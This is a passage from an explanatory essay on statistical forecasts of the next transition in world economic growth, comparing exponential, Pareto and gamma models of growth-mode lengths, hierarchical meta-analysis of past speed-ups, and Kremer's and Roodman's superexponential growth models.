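The posterior from the Jeffreys prior has exactly the same 95% range, so the Bayesian calculation adds no precision. The 14% is an average over rates that differ more than twentyfold. It is a reasonable number to bet on, but one or two more transitions in the record could change it a lot.

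The estimate also depends on the prior. If every rate is equally likely beforehand, the exponent in the formula rises from 2 to 3, as it would if history contained one more transition. The following table shows how this and other changes to the assumed distribution affect the estimate, with industry at ten doublings in every case.

| Assumed distribution of mode lengths | Transition within 2 doublings | Within 5 | Median further wait |
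|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, Jeffreys prior | 14% | 29% | 11 doublings |
| Exponential, all rates equally likely beforehand | 20% | 41% | 7 |
| Exponential, rate fixed at 10% | 18% | 39% | 7 |
| Pareto, after adding 1 to each length | 5% | 10% | 175 |
| Pareto, after adding 10 to each length | 9% | 20% | 24 |
| Gamma, lengths varying by about a third | 48% | 82% | 2 |

### If long modes tend to last longer still

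Erdil's alternative to the exponential is the Pareto distribution, which makes very long modes much more likely. Under a Pareto distribution, a mode's chance of ending at any given moment falls as it ages, roughly in inverse proportion to its length so far.

The calculation is almost the same, because the logarithm of a Pareto variable is exponential. Erdil adds 1 to each length, so that the distribution can start from zero, and takes natural logarithms. The two completed modes become ln 9.9 = 2.29 and ln 8.5 = 2.14, and the current one becomes ln 11 = 2.40, for a total of 6.83. The chance of at least x more doublings is then

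(6.83 / (6.83 + ln((11 + x)/11)))²

Using the same record and changing only the assumed shape gives about a 5% chance of a transition within two doublings and a median of about 175 more.

Erdil prefers the exponential model because a count of doublings is already a logarithm. A growth mode lasting 9,000 doublings would multiply world product by a number with 2,710 digits, which Erdil doubts is physically possible, but the Pareto model gives a 25% chance of more than 9,000 further doublings. Even its median of 175 further doublings would multiply world product by about 5 × 10^52.

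This is a good objection to the Pareto tail, but it does not show that a transition will come sooner. Growth that runs into a physical limit slows or stops, which ends the mode without starting a faster one. Both of Erdil's models assume that every mode ends in a transition, because both completed modes did. If the industrial mode could also end in stagnation, the chance of a transition would be lower than either model gives. The exponential model also has an implausible tail, with a 5% chance of more than 92 further doublings.

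The median of 175 doublings also depends heavily on the 1 that Erdil adds. This number sets how long a mode must last before its chance of ending starts to fall noticeably. Adding 10 instead cuts the median to 24 doublings, and adding a very large number brings back the exponential distribution. We can't choose between these numbers using only two completed modes of similar length.

Data from other fields give some support to heavy tails. Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, studied 6.8 million solutions to 6,700 tasks in nine domains, from superconducting materials to Formula 1 racing, and counted the attempts between one record and the next. Most records came in bursts separated by very long pauses, and the longer a task had gone without a record, the longer the remaining wait was likely to be.

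In the model Yin and Wang built to explain this, the median remaining wait is about equal to the wait so far, as long as both are short compared with the whole history of the task. If the same were true of the industrial mode, the median wait would be 10 more doublings, with a 17% chance of a transition within the next two. These figures are much closer to Erdil's exponential than to the Pareto version, so a heavy tail does not necessarily imply a wait of 175 doublings.

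The comparison is loose, however, because a record in one task is a far smaller event than a change in the growth of the world economy. Some of the pattern may also come from mixing easy and hard tasks, since a task that has gone long without a record is more likely to be hard.

The astrophysicist Richard Gott reached the same formula from a thing's age alone, by assuming that we are not observing it at a special moment in its life. For something that has lasted 10 doublings, the chance of at least x more is 10/(10 + x). *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* criticises the rule for giving high probabilities to very long futures. In 1993, for example, the rule implied a one in twenty chance that the journal *Nature*, then 123 years old, would keep publishing for more than another 2,337 years. Gott counted his predictions as successes, but his 95% intervals were so wide that almost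 any outcome would have fallen inside them.

For the industrial mode, Gott's rule gives a 5% chance of more than 190 further doublings, while Erdil's exponential model gives a 5% chance of more than 92. The medians are nearly the same, at 10 doublings for Gott's rule and 11 for Erdil's model. Knowing how long foraging and farming lasted therefore lowers the estimated chance of a very late transition but hardly changes the median.

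### Whether the present mode is overdue

Hanson draws a different conclusion from the same lengths in the essay for IEEE Spectrum. He counts nine doublings for foraging, seven for farming and ten so far for industry. If the eras have similar lengths for some unknown reason, he writes, the next transition already seems overdue. If industry instead lasts 16 doublings, as the growth of animal brains did, the transition would come around 2075.

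Hanson's paper converts the length of each past mode into what he calls a sample date. In the CES fit, industry would have ended in 1976 if it had lasted as long as farming, and in 1996 if it had lasted as long as foraging. Both dates had passed when he wrote. He also tried counting only the doublings after a mode becomes dominant, which industry does in 2020 in that fit. At 6.3 years per doubling, 7.6 more doublings lead to about 2067 and 8.9 to about 2075. Whether industry is overdue to end or has barely begun depends on when the count starts, and a transition as gradual as the industrial one has no obvious starting point.

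The essay that Finney reposted allows for up to about seven more industrial doublings, or seventy years, if modes have similar numbers of doublings.

A mode can be overdue only if its chance of ending rises with age, as a person's chance of dying does. The gamma distribution can model this. It generalizes the exponential by adding a shape parameter, which can make the lengths more regular. With a shape of 10, lengths typically differ from their average by about a third. Combining this with the same prior on the overall scale gives a 48% chance of a transition within two doublings and 82% within five, compared with 14% and 29% for the exponential.

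It therefore matters a great deal whether modes have similar lengths. If lengths followed an exponential distribution, two of them would be as close together as 8.9 and 7.5 doublings only 9% of the time, compared with 30% under the gamma distribution. However, a third mode would be more likely to reach ten doublings under the exponential (39%) than under the gamma (29%). Taking both into account, the record is about two and a half times as probable if lengths are regular.

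That is weak evidence, and it overstates the case for regularity, because a shape of 10 is a convenient choice for two lengths already known to be close. Their closeness also depends on the estimate of 10,000 humans two million years ago. If there were 200,000, the lengths would be 4.6 and 7.5 doublings, and an exponential distribution would produce two lengths at least that close 24% of the time.

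Erdil also tried a gamma distribution and found that the transition would come slightly later than with the exponential. The gamma's shape was unknown too, so the lengths could be more or less regular than under the exponential.

Even when something's chance of ending rises with age, long survival doesn't always make it overdue. Ord shows that if the chance rises as any fixed power of age, but its overall level is sufficiently uncertain, long survival can still be a sign of a long future. This doesn't apply to human beings, because their chance of dying rises exponentially in later life and millions of recorded lifespans establish its level. For growth modes, forecasters have to estimate both the level and the rate of increase from two lifespans.

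### Years, doublings and other clocks

All these calculations measure the wait in doublings of world product. The formula for a constant, unknown rate also works with any other unit. The three eras add up to about 2.01 million calendar years, and multiplying that by 0.414 gives a median wait of around 830,000 years.

Other clocks measure human activity in each era. *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a later essay on Hanson's blog, notes that roughly similar numbers of humans lived in each of the three eras, which suggests using years of human life as a clock. Over a long period of exponential growth, the total is approximately the final population times the doubling time, divided by ln 2. For foraging, 4 million people and a doubling time of 224,000 years give 1.3 trillion years of life. Farming ended with about 750 million people, which gives about 1.0 trillion, and population estimates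 since 1750 give about 0.7 trillion for industry.

Applying the same method to De Long's figures gives the total output of each era in 1990 dollars. The next table compares the four clocks, assuming that world product keeps doubling every 19 years and population averages 9.5 billion.

| Clock | Foraging | Farming | Industry so far | Median further wait | Chance within a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
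| Calendar years | 2 million | 10,000 | 280 | 830,000 years | 0.01% |
| Doublings of world product | 8.9 | 7.5 | 10 | 210 years | 30% |
| Years of human life | 1.3 trillion | 1.0 trillion | 0.7 trillion | 130 years | 43% |
| Total output | $106 trillion | $97 trillion | $2,700 trillion | 9 years | over 99% |

The choice of clock changes the answer more than any choice of prior or distribution, but the record provides some evidence against the two extreme clocks, calendar years and dollars of output. If the chance of a transition were constant per calendar year, two waits as unequal as 2 million and 10,000 years would occur only about 1% of the time. If it were constant per dollar of output, there would be only a 0.5% chance of a mode lasting as long as industry has, given the lengths of the first two. That chance rises to 5% without De Long's adjustment for new goods. Clocks based on doublings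 or years of human life easily pass this kind of test.

A forecaster who looks for a unit in which two past waits are similar will usually find one, so the similarity is no evidence that a third wait will match. A good reason for using a particular unit has to come from an account of what causes transitions.

Hanson offers two such accounts. The first is that a new mode has to wait for a certain scale. For example, the essay that Finney reposted suggests that farming may need a sufficient density of foragers, and industry may need enough farmers. This explains why the size of the economy should matter more than the number of years, but not why the thresholds should be equally far apart. The next threshold could be two doublings away or fifty, or there might be none.

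In the second account, the number of chances to discover a new mode each year is proportional to the size of the economy. If each unit of economic activity carries the same chance of discovery, the right clock is total output rather than the number of doublings, but total output fits the record badly. If the chances depend instead on the number of people, because people make the discoveries, the clock is years of human life.

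This account also conflicts with a constant chance per doubling. In steady exponential growth, about half of everything an era has produced comes from its latest doubling. The chance of a discovery would therefore double with each doubling of the economy, and the transition would tend to come when the economy was near a predictable size, as Hanson points out. An economy that had grown well beyond that size without a transition would be overdue for one, unless discoveries had become harder to make.

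Erdil's constant rate requires a different assumption, for example that thresholds are scattered randomly and evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that growth from $1 billion to $2 billion is as likely to cross one as growth from $100 trillion to $200 trillion. This is possible, but neither past transition is understood well enough to confirm it.

Forecasts of particular technologies also have to choose what counts as a trial. Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy counts the time, researchers or computing power spent trying to build AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the central date moves between the 2030s and mid-century depending partly on this choice.

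The clocks would diverge further if growth slowed. If the world economy stopped growing altogether, a transition would never come on the doubling clock. On a clock of human life, the median wait would be only about 150 years, because eight billion people would still be alive and inventing things.

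## Hierarchical models that pool the past transitions

A forecaster can use Bayesian methods to estimate the size of the next transition, as Erdil does for its date. The usual tool is a hierarchical model, which separates real differences between transitions from errors in measuring them, while the t interval mixes the two. Medical statisticians use the same model for meta-analysis, the pooling of results from several studies, and most of what they know about how it behaves with two or three cases comes from that work.

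### How the model works

Each past transition has a true speed-up θ, measured as a base-2 logarithm. Nobody observes θ directly. The historical data give an estimate y, which misses θ by an error with standard deviation σ. The model also assumes that the true speed-ups are themselves draws from a common normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ:

θ ~ N(μ, τ²)

y ~ N(θ, σ²)

The between-transition spread, τ, is how much the transitions' true speed-ups differ. If τ is 0, all transitions have the same speed-up. If τ is 1, their speed-ups typically vary by a factor of two around the centre, and if τ is 5, by a factor of 32.

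When the errors are equally large, the best estimate of each true speed-up is a weighted average of its own observation, with weight τ²/(τ² + σ²), and the mean of all the observations. If τ is small compared with σ, the observations differ mostly because of error, so the model moves the estimates close to the mean. If τ is large compared with σ, the estimates stay close to the observations.

The forecast for a new transition combines two uncertainties. Noma and Schwarzer (2026), in *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation*, set out the steps. For a given τ, the mean of n observations misses μ with variance (τ² + σ²)/n. The new case then differs from μ with variance τ². Adding these gives

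θ_new ~ N(mean of y, τ² + (τ² + σ²)/n)

This step works only if the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, as Kronthaler and Held (2025) state in *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method*. A forecaster with a specific reason to expect a smaller or larger speed-up next time would have to build that reason into the model.

### A forecast from two speed-ups

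Hanson's CES fit has economic speed-ups of 7.9 for farming and 7.2 for industry. Suppose that σ is 1, so that each is typically wrong by a factor of two. This is a reasonable guess, since changing the starting population of the foraging era or the start date of the farming era moves the farming figure by about 0.7 to 1. Suppose also that every value of μ is equally likely beforehand (a flat prior). With n = 2, the forecast has a mean of 7.55 and a variance of 1.5τ² + 0.5, so the 95% range is

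7.55 ± 1.96 × √(1.5τ² + 0.5)

The table shows the result for four values of τ, with the doubling time that would follow from the fitted industrial mode's 6.3 years.

| Spread τ | Pooled estimates for farming and industry | 95% range for the next speed-up | Next doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.55 and 7.55 | 72-fold to 490-fold | 5 to 32 days |
| 0.5 | 7.62 and 7.48 | 53-fold to 670-fold | 3 to 44 days |
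| 2 | 7.83 and 7.27 | 6-fold to 6,000-fold | 9 hours to 13 months |
| 5 | 7.89 and 7.21 | 23-fold slowdown to 800,000-fold | 4 minutes to 146 years |

The central forecast is 187-fold in every row because τ affects only the width of the distribution. A speed-up of at least tenfold is likely across much of the table, with a probability of 95% if τ is 2 and 75% if τ is 5. These probabilities assume that there will be a next transition and that it is exchangeable with the last two.

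Measurement error matters much less than τ unless τ is small. Doubling σ to 2 widens the range to between 23-fold and 1,500-fold when τ = 0.5, but changes it little when τ = 2, to between 4-fold and 8,700-fold.

### Why two values say little about the spread

The observed speed-ups are 0.7 apart. Even if all transitions were identical, errors of this size would put two observations further apart than that 62% of the time. For a given τ, the probability of seeing this gap is proportional to

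(1 + τ²)^(−1/2) × e^(−0.1225/(1 + τ²))

The observed gap is only 1.9 times as probable under a spread of τ = 0.5 as under τ = 2, and about four times as probable as under τ = 5. A forecaster who thought τ = 5 four times as likely as τ = 0.5 before seeing the data would now find them about equally likely.

A common way to estimate τ² is to subtract both error variances from the squared gap between the two observations and halve the result. For the speed-ups, this gives (0.49 − 1 − 1)/2 = −0.76. A variance cannot be negative, so the estimate is conventionally set to zero, which would mean that all transitions are equally large.

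Friede, Röver and colleagues (2016), in *Meta-analysis of two studies in the presence of heterogeneity*, simulated how often this estimate is zero when cases do differ. With two equally sized trials, the estimate was zero 47% of the time when the true spread was 1.25 times the measurement error, and 29% when the spread was 2.5 times the error. An estimate of zero for the two speed-ups is therefore no reason to believe that transitions are alike.

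A Bayesian forecaster averages over τ instead of estimating it, which requires a prior. In *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, Gelman (2006) shows that the obvious priors for expressing ignorance and letting the data determine the result fail with two cases.

A uniform prior on τ fails because the probability of the data falls only roughly as 1/τ as τ grows. The area under that curve is infinite, so the posterior concentrates on infinitely large spreads. Setting a maximum for τ doesn't solve the problem, because the result then depends on the maximum chosen. For the two speed-ups, the posterior median of τ is 2.2 with a maximum of 10, 7.5 with 100 and 24 with 1,000.

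Making every value of log τ equally likely fails in the opposite direction. The data can never rule out τ = 0, and this prior has infinite weight near zero, so the posterior collapses onto identical transitions. The two attempts at neutrality thus lead to an infinitely wide forecast and to the narrowest one in the table. (The t interval amounts to using the second prior with σ = 0, which avoids the collapse only because exact observations that differ do rule out τ = 0.)

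A third case makes the uniform prior on τ usable in principle. Gelman tried it on the effects of test coaching in three schools and got a posterior with an extremely long tail of implausibly large spreads. The same happens if we include animal brains to get a third speed-up. The median of τ is then a sensible 1.1, but there is a 5% chance that τ exceeds 13.7, in which case speed-ups would typically vary by a factor of more than about 13,000.

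Gelman recommends the uniform prior only when there are about five or more groups. With fewer, he prefers a weakly informative prior, which is deliberately vaguer than one's actual knowledge but makes absurd values unlikely. For the three schools he used a half-Cauchy distribution, which is highest at zero and falls off slowly. He set its scale to 25 points because he expected the spread to be well below 100. In a later blog post, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018), he favours a half-normal distribution with a scale of 1. This is the right-hand half of a bell curve centred on zero, and its tail is much thinner than the half-Cauchy's.

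The next table applies half-normal priors of three different scales to the two economic speed-ups.

| Scale of the prior on τ | Median τ before the data | Median τ after the data | 95% range for the next speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 31-fold to 1,100-fold |
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 10-fold to 3,500-fold |
| 5 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 2-fold slowdown to 76,000-fold |

The data do pull the larger spreads down, but the forecast still follows the prior. Medical statisticians have found the same thing. *Summarizing empirical information on between-study heterogeneity for Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis* (2022) gives an example with two studies in which the posterior for the spread is very similar to the prior. Medical statisticians can at least base their priors on earlier meta-analyses, which show how much the results of similar trials usually differ, but nobody has earlier sets of economic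 transitions to use in the same way.

The best substitute may be the smaller speed-ups in Hanson's other fits, which lie between 1.9 and 3.9. Some of these may be artefacts of the fitting, but a forecaster who thinks they could be real should not choose a prior that makes a τ of 2 or 3 very unlikely. This supports a prior scale of at least 2, and so a range at least as wide as 10-fold to 3,500-fold.

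### How the methods perform with a few studies

Meta-analyses this small are common. According to *Edgington's Combination Method for Two-Study Meta-Analysis* (2026), 36% of those in the Cochrane Database, a large collection of medical reviews, include only two studies. With only two studies, the German health-care institute IQWiG assumes by default that both have the same true effect, rather than estimating the spread. If their results differ substantially, it describes the evidence in words instead of calculating an average.

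Statisticians test the alternatives by simulating thousands of meta-analyses with a known answer and counting how often a method's 95% interval contains that answer. This percentage is the method's coverage, and it should be close to 95%. Friede, Röver and colleagues (2016), in *Meta-analysis of few small studies in orphan diseases*, ran 10,000 simulations of three small trials, modelled on studies of liver transplants in children. The true spread was 0.75 on a logarithmic scale.

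| Method | Coverage | Average length of interval |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated spread treated as exact | 92% | 2.5 |
| Knapp-Hartung (a method based on the t distribution) | 99.9% | 5.6 |
| Half-normal prior, scale 0.5 | 94% | 2.4 |
| Half-normal prior, scale 1 | 98% | 3.0 |
| Uniform prior from 0 to 4 | 100% | 4.8 |

The first and second rows use the same standard estimate of the spread, which was zero in 52% of the simulations. The intervals are for the average effect, which is easier to estimate than the effect in a new case.

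The methods based on the t distribution can become useless with two trials. In an example from Friede and colleagues, two of these transplant trials each found a statistically significant effect of the drug, but the combined interval for the odds ratio ran from about 0 to 129, where 1 means no effect.

Bayesian intervals did better in these tests, but only when the prior suited the true spread. With two trials and a half-normal prior of scale 0.5, coverage was reasonable for true spreads up to 0.5 and dropped considerably beyond that. In the simulations in *Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis of aggregate data on clinical events* (2025), intervals were likewise too narrow when the prior put too much weight on small spreads, and too wide when it put too much on large ones. The good coverage of half-normal priors in medicine therefore does not carry over to economic transitions, where nobody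 knows which scale is right.

Forecasting a new case is harder still. The usual prediction interval in meta-analysis uses a t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom, so it is undefined for two cases. Noma and Schwarzer found that with around five studies, such intervals contain the new value much less often than the intended 95% of the time. Their method replaces the single estimate of τ with a distribution of values compatible with the data, derived without a prior, and its coverage came closer to 95%. A related method by Kronthaler and Held typically reached 95% coverage with more than three studies.

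Noma and Schwarzer tested their method on four or more studies. Applied to the two speed-ups with σ = 1, it gives a range from no change to about 35,000-fold, even though it puts 62% weight on τ = 0. The t interval for the same two cases is almost identical, at 0.9-fold to 39,000-fold, so the more refined method does not make up for the missing cases.

### Adding regions and countries

People took up farming independently in several parts of the world, and dozens of countries have industrialised. A forecaster might count each of these cases as an extra transition. If each transition had ten regional speed-ups, centred on 7.9 for farming and 7.2 for industry on a log2 scale, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group, pooling all twenty would give a t interval of about 40-fold to 880-fold.

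That interval would instead estimate how much growth speeds up when one more region takes up farming or industry. The next transition would be a new kind of event, and the regional cases are still examples of only two kinds. The model needs a third level to account for this. Regions vary around the centre for their kind of transition, and those centres vary around μ with spread τ. Data from more regions would make the estimate of each centre more precise but would not add a third centre.

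Even measuring both centres perfectly would therefore help little. With σ = 0 the forecast variance falls from 1.5τ² + 0.5 to 1.5τ², and for τ = 2 the range narrows only from 6–6,000-fold to 7–5,200-fold. More precise data would make it easier to tell whether the two kinds differ, but the estimate of the spread would still depend on the single gap between the two centres. In the two-trial simulations by Friede and colleagues, when the true spread was 1, the share of zero estimates of the spread fell from 29% to 8% as the number of patients per trial rose from 25 to 400.

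Huang, Röver and Friede (2025) tried something similar with medical trials in *Utilizing subgroup information in random-effects meta-analysis of few studies*. They split each trial into two groups, such as men and women, and estimated the spread from the groups. For one treatment arm in two trials of an inhaled antibiotic, this narrowed the interval for the hazard ratio from 0.03–15.9 to 0.26–1.80. Much of the narrowing came from using a t distribution with three degrees of freedom instead of one.

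The resulting estimate of spread mixes differences between trials with differences within them. If two equally large trials are each split in half, Huang and colleagues' formula implies that the estimate of τ² averages two thirds of the true value plus a third of the average squared difference between halves of the same trial. They accept this, and even choose the groups that differ most, because overestimating the spread makes the interval for the average effect more conservative. Applying this method to economic transitions would mean using the variation between farming regions in place of the unknown variation between farming, industry and whatever comes next.

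National industrialisations are also not independent of one another. Industry spread from Britain, and countries that industrialised later copied its machines and traded with countries that already had them. If the speed-ups of m countries have a correlation of ρ between each pair, they count as only m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent cases for estimating the average speed-up. With a correlation of 0.5, thirty countries count as about two.

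National figures also don't measure how much the world economy sped up, because latecomers can grow very fast for a while by catching up. Britain had nobody to catch up with, and its growth sped up much less. One set of estimates puts its output growth at about 0.6% a year from 1476 to 1781 and 2% a year from then until the early twentieth century, a 3.3-fold increase.

The independent origins of farming are better evidence, although archaeologists have to infer early growth from indirect traces. Garfinkel uses such evidence to argue for separate regional accelerations. If these accelerations varied by a factor of four, for example, it would be odd to assume that different kinds of transition vary by less. Regional data could therefore suggest a rough minimum for τ, but not the maximum that a forecaster needs to rule out very wide ranges.

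### What the model still offers

The hierarchical model makes explicit the assumption behind the forecast's precision, without making the forecast more precise. Forecasting a speed-up between 50-fold and 700-fold from these two cases requires assuming a τ of about 0.5, which others can then question. Hanson's range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks depends on the same kind of assumption, but without a stated value.

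The model also carries errors in the data through to the forecast, including correlated errors. For example, an error in the farming era's doubling time pushes the two speed-ups in opposite directions. If the three doubling times are equally uncertain, the errors in the two speed-ups have a correlation of −0.5 and partly cancel in the average. The forecast variance is then 1.5τ² + 0.25, instead of the 1.5τ² + 0.5 it would be if the errors were independent.

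Using the known errors also prevents false precision when two results happen to agree. In another example from Friede and colleagues, two very imprecise drug trials gave nearly equal estimates of 1.88 and 2.05. The standard error of their average was 0.089 when calculated only from the gap between the estimates, but 0.765 when calculated from the trials' own errors.

The t interval has the same weakness, which is why it changed so much when Hanson revised the farming speed-up from 7.2 to 7.9. In the hierarchical model with σ = 1 and τ = 2, the same revision moves the 95% range only from 5–4,700-fold to 6–6,000-fold.

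## Models in which growth accelerates continuously

The forecasts so far all start from a list of separate transitions, and the list is so short that the results depend mostly on the assumptions. In another family of models, which requires no such list, the percentage growth rate rises as the economy gets larger. This is called superexponential growth. On this view, growth has been speeding up for as long as people have farmed, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions are periods when it sped up more than usual.

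### Why the curve reaches infinity

The simplest version makes the growth rate of a quantity y, such as population or world product, depend on y itself:

growth rate = s · y^B

The constant s sets the general pace of growth, and B sets how strongly the growth rate depends on the economy's size. If B is 0, the growth rate is constant, so growth is exponential. If B is 1, doubling the economy's size doubles its growth rate. If B is 0.55, doubling the size raises the growth rate by 46%.

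With any B above zero, y becomes infinite at a definite date. Each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before, which is 0.68 times for a B of 0.55. If the next doubling takes 16 years, the following ones take about 11, 7 and 5 years, and infinitely many of them fit into 50 years, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never adds up to more than 1. The algebra is short. The quantity y^(−B) falls by the same amount, sB, every year, so it must eventually reach zero, and y is infinite when it does. The time left is

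1 / (B × current growth rate)

World product grew 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019. Starting from that rate, the formula puts the explosion 27 years away for a B of 1, 50 years for 0.55 and about 270 years for 0.1. A smaller B postpones the explosion but does not prevent it. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of population estimates, and their curve put the explosion in 2026.

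### More people, more ideas

A curve's fit to past data is not enough reason to expect the pattern to continue. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, derived the curve from two assumptions about how people lived before industrialization.

In Kremer's model, output is A · p^α, where A is the level of technology and p is population. The power α is below 1 because land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the last. Kremer makes the Malthusian assumption that population grows until income per head falls back to subsistence. Population is then always as large as technology allows, in proportion to A^(1/(1−α)).

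He also assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are. A better plough design can serve any number of farmers at once, so twice as many people produce twice as many ideas and everyone can use all of them. Technology therefore grows at a rate g · p, where g is research productivity per person. Together the two assumptions give

population growth rate = g · p / (1 − α)

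This is the superexponential equation with B equal to 1. More people have more ideas, the ideas raise output, and the extra output feeds more people.

Growth can still accelerate if ideas become harder to find. Suppose each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, so the same effort brings ever smaller percentage gains. If land accounts for a third of output, B falls only to about two thirds. With that land share, Kremer's formula implies that acceleration stops only if a 1% rise in technology lowers each person's percentage contribution to progress by 3% or more.

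A reader can estimate B by hand from his population table. Between 10,000 BCE and 1960, population rose 755-fold and its growth rate rose 448-fold, from 0.0045% to 2.0% a year, which implies a B of 0.92. Between 5000 BCE and 1960, population rose 604-fold and its growth rate rose 60-fold, which implies a B of 0.64. The starting date affects the estimate, as it did for growth modes, but growth accelerates either way.

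Kremer also looked for evidence that does not depend on the timing of growth. Melting ice sheets had cut several parts of the world off from one another. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, reports that the five regions Kremer compared ranked in the same order by technology in 1500 as by population in 10,000 BCE. Two random rankings of five regions would match once in 120 times. Five regions is still a small sample, and Davidson notes that Eurasia may have started with more plants and animals suitable for farming than Australia, which would explain part of the ranking without any effect of population on ideas.

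### Roodman's model

Kremer fitted his equation by ordinary regression, which adds a separate random error to each observed growth rate. Roodman objects that history does not forget its accidents in this way. If growth depends on size, a plague that halves the economy also slows everything that follows. He wrote his own model in 2020, with data up to 2019, and posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in May 2026. It builds the accidents into the growth process:

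dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y) dt + σ·Y^(1+B/2) dW

Here Y is world product and dY is its change over an instant dt. The terms in brackets are the predictable part: the self-reinforcing growth described above and a constant rate of gain or loss, δ. The last term is the random part, where dW is the next tiny step of a random walk and σ sets how large the shocks are. Roodman chose the power 1 + B/2 for convenience, because it makes the model equivalent to one that financial economists already use for interest rates, which has exact formulas for the probability of every outcome. He acknowledges that this choice may misstate how random history has been.

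The shocks greatly affect when growth explodes. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a plain-language account of the work, describes twenty runs of the fitted model starting from 10,000 BCE. In one run the economy explodes by 3000 BCE, while in others it still has not exploded by 5000 CE. The median explosion year for that starting point, which Roodman calculated directly from the model's formulas, is 1527 CE. On this view, an acceleration like the Industrial Revolution was almost certain to happen eventually, but its date was largely luck.

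To fit the model, Roodman calculates how probable each estimate of world product was, given the previous one and the number of years between them. He then chooses the parameters that make the whole series most probable. The method can handle uneven gaps, which matters because the first two estimates are 5,000 years apart and the last two only nine. He gives the oldest figures about a third of the weight of modern ones, using the error margins from HYDE. When he tried the procedure on artificial histories with a known B, its estimates of B had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.136 for a regression like Kremer's.

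His preferred sample has 36 estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2019. It gives a B of 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05, which rules out exponential growth if the model is right. When the model starts from the world product of 2019, the median explosion year is 2047, with a standard error of 8 years, and the chance of no explosion ever is about 1 in 10^69.

That standard error measures how precisely the data determine the median, so it is not a prediction interval. Davidson used the model to estimate when world product will first grow by more than 30% in a year. The median estimate is 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065.

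An explosion in the 2040s also requires growth to jump abruptly from its current rate, because the model predicts growth from the size of the economy, not from its recent growth rate. Without the random shocks, an explosion 28 years after 2019 and a B of 0.55 imply growth of about 6.5% a year at the start, whereas the actual rate was 3.7%. A curve with the same B that starts from the actual rate explodes around 2069.

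### How far the date moves

Roodman repeated the estimate with other samples and with deliberately altered data.

| Data | B | Median explosion year |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred: from 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 |
| From 1,000,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 1,000,000 BCE, annual figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Preferred, with early figures lowered | 0.49 | 2050 |
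| Preferred, with early figures raised | 0.62 | 2043 |

He prefers to start in 10,000 BCE because language, which appeared only 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, changed how ideas spread. The model fitted to the longer series, with annual figures after 1950, also gives the strange result that humanity as it was a million years ago had a 98% chance of never taking off. Either our ancestors were very lucky, or one set of parameters cannot describe both them and us. He prefers figures for each decade because the booms and slumps in annual ones lower the estimate of B.

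The test with altered data is more limited than it seems. Roodman multiplied or divided the figure for 10,000 BCE by 2.7 and later figures by progressively less, in line with HYDE's margins. World product has doubled about 15.5 times since 10,000 BCE, and this change adds or removes only 1.4 doublings. The test shows that a general tilt in the early data hardly matters, but not what would happen if only the figure for 1 CE were wrong. That kind of error can reverse the trend within the farming era.

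New data change the predicted explosion date more than errors in old data do. When Roodman used data only through 2000, the median explosion year was 2031. Adding the next 19 years of data moved it 16 years later, to 2047, because growth in those years was slower than the model predicted.

The forecast depends most on which quantity the model is fitted to. When fitted to population instead of world product, the model gives a median explosion year of 2175, with a standard error of 48 years, presumably because birth rates have fallen so far. It fails when fitted to income per head, since the median simulated history explodes by 6600 BCE. Income was flat for millennia and then rose suddenly, a pattern that a single smooth law cannot produce.

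Roodman also checked where each observation fell within the range the model predicted for it. If the model were correct, these positions would be scattered at random. Most are close to the middle, but they rise steadily through 1820, 1870 and 1913 and fall steadily from 1960 onwards. The pattern is sharper when the model is fitted only to earlier data. This means that growth was faster than the model predicted during industrialisation and has been slower since.

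### What an infinite forecast means

Roodman follows the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who hold that infinities in a model "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime", and he does not expect output to become infinite. As the economy approaches the critical date, something that could safely be left out of the model earlier starts to matter.

Roodman suggests several ways in which the equation may be unrealistic. Real inventions take time to spread, while in the equation every gain is reinvested instantly. An economy that advances in finite steps can reach enormous numbers but never infinity. People also change how much they save, invest and consume as circumstances change, while the equation holds these habits fixed. Finally, production uses up energy and natural resources. In a related simulation, Roodman added a stock of resources that renewed itself slowly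 and shrank as output rose. The economy still took off, but it exhausted the stock almost at once and output collapsed to nearly nothing.

He therefore reads 2047 as a sign of instability. World product could rise far beyond anything on record, most plausibly through AI, or it could crash. The simulation also shows that a model with an impossible ending need not be worthless, because a small, realistic addition removes the infinity and keeps the acceleration.

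This reading makes the forecast much less precise, because it replaces a date for infinite output with a tendency to diverge, upwards or downwards, which is compatible with almost anything except steady growth. In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman says he would mix a little of the model into a conventional forecast of slow growth, which raises the odds of extreme outcomes without making them the central expectation.

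### Whether growth really sped up before industry

Garfinkel's essay is the main challenge to the claim that growth accelerated continuously. He tests the hypothesis that the growth rate rose roughly in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century, as Kremer's simple model predicts.

His central point is that data from the industrial era cannot test whether growth accelerates continuously. Suppose population had not grown at all before 1700 and had then grown at a steady 2% a year. A regression over the whole period would still find a B well above zero, because it does not distinguish a gradual rise in growth from a single jump. Distinguishing them requires data from before the industrial era.

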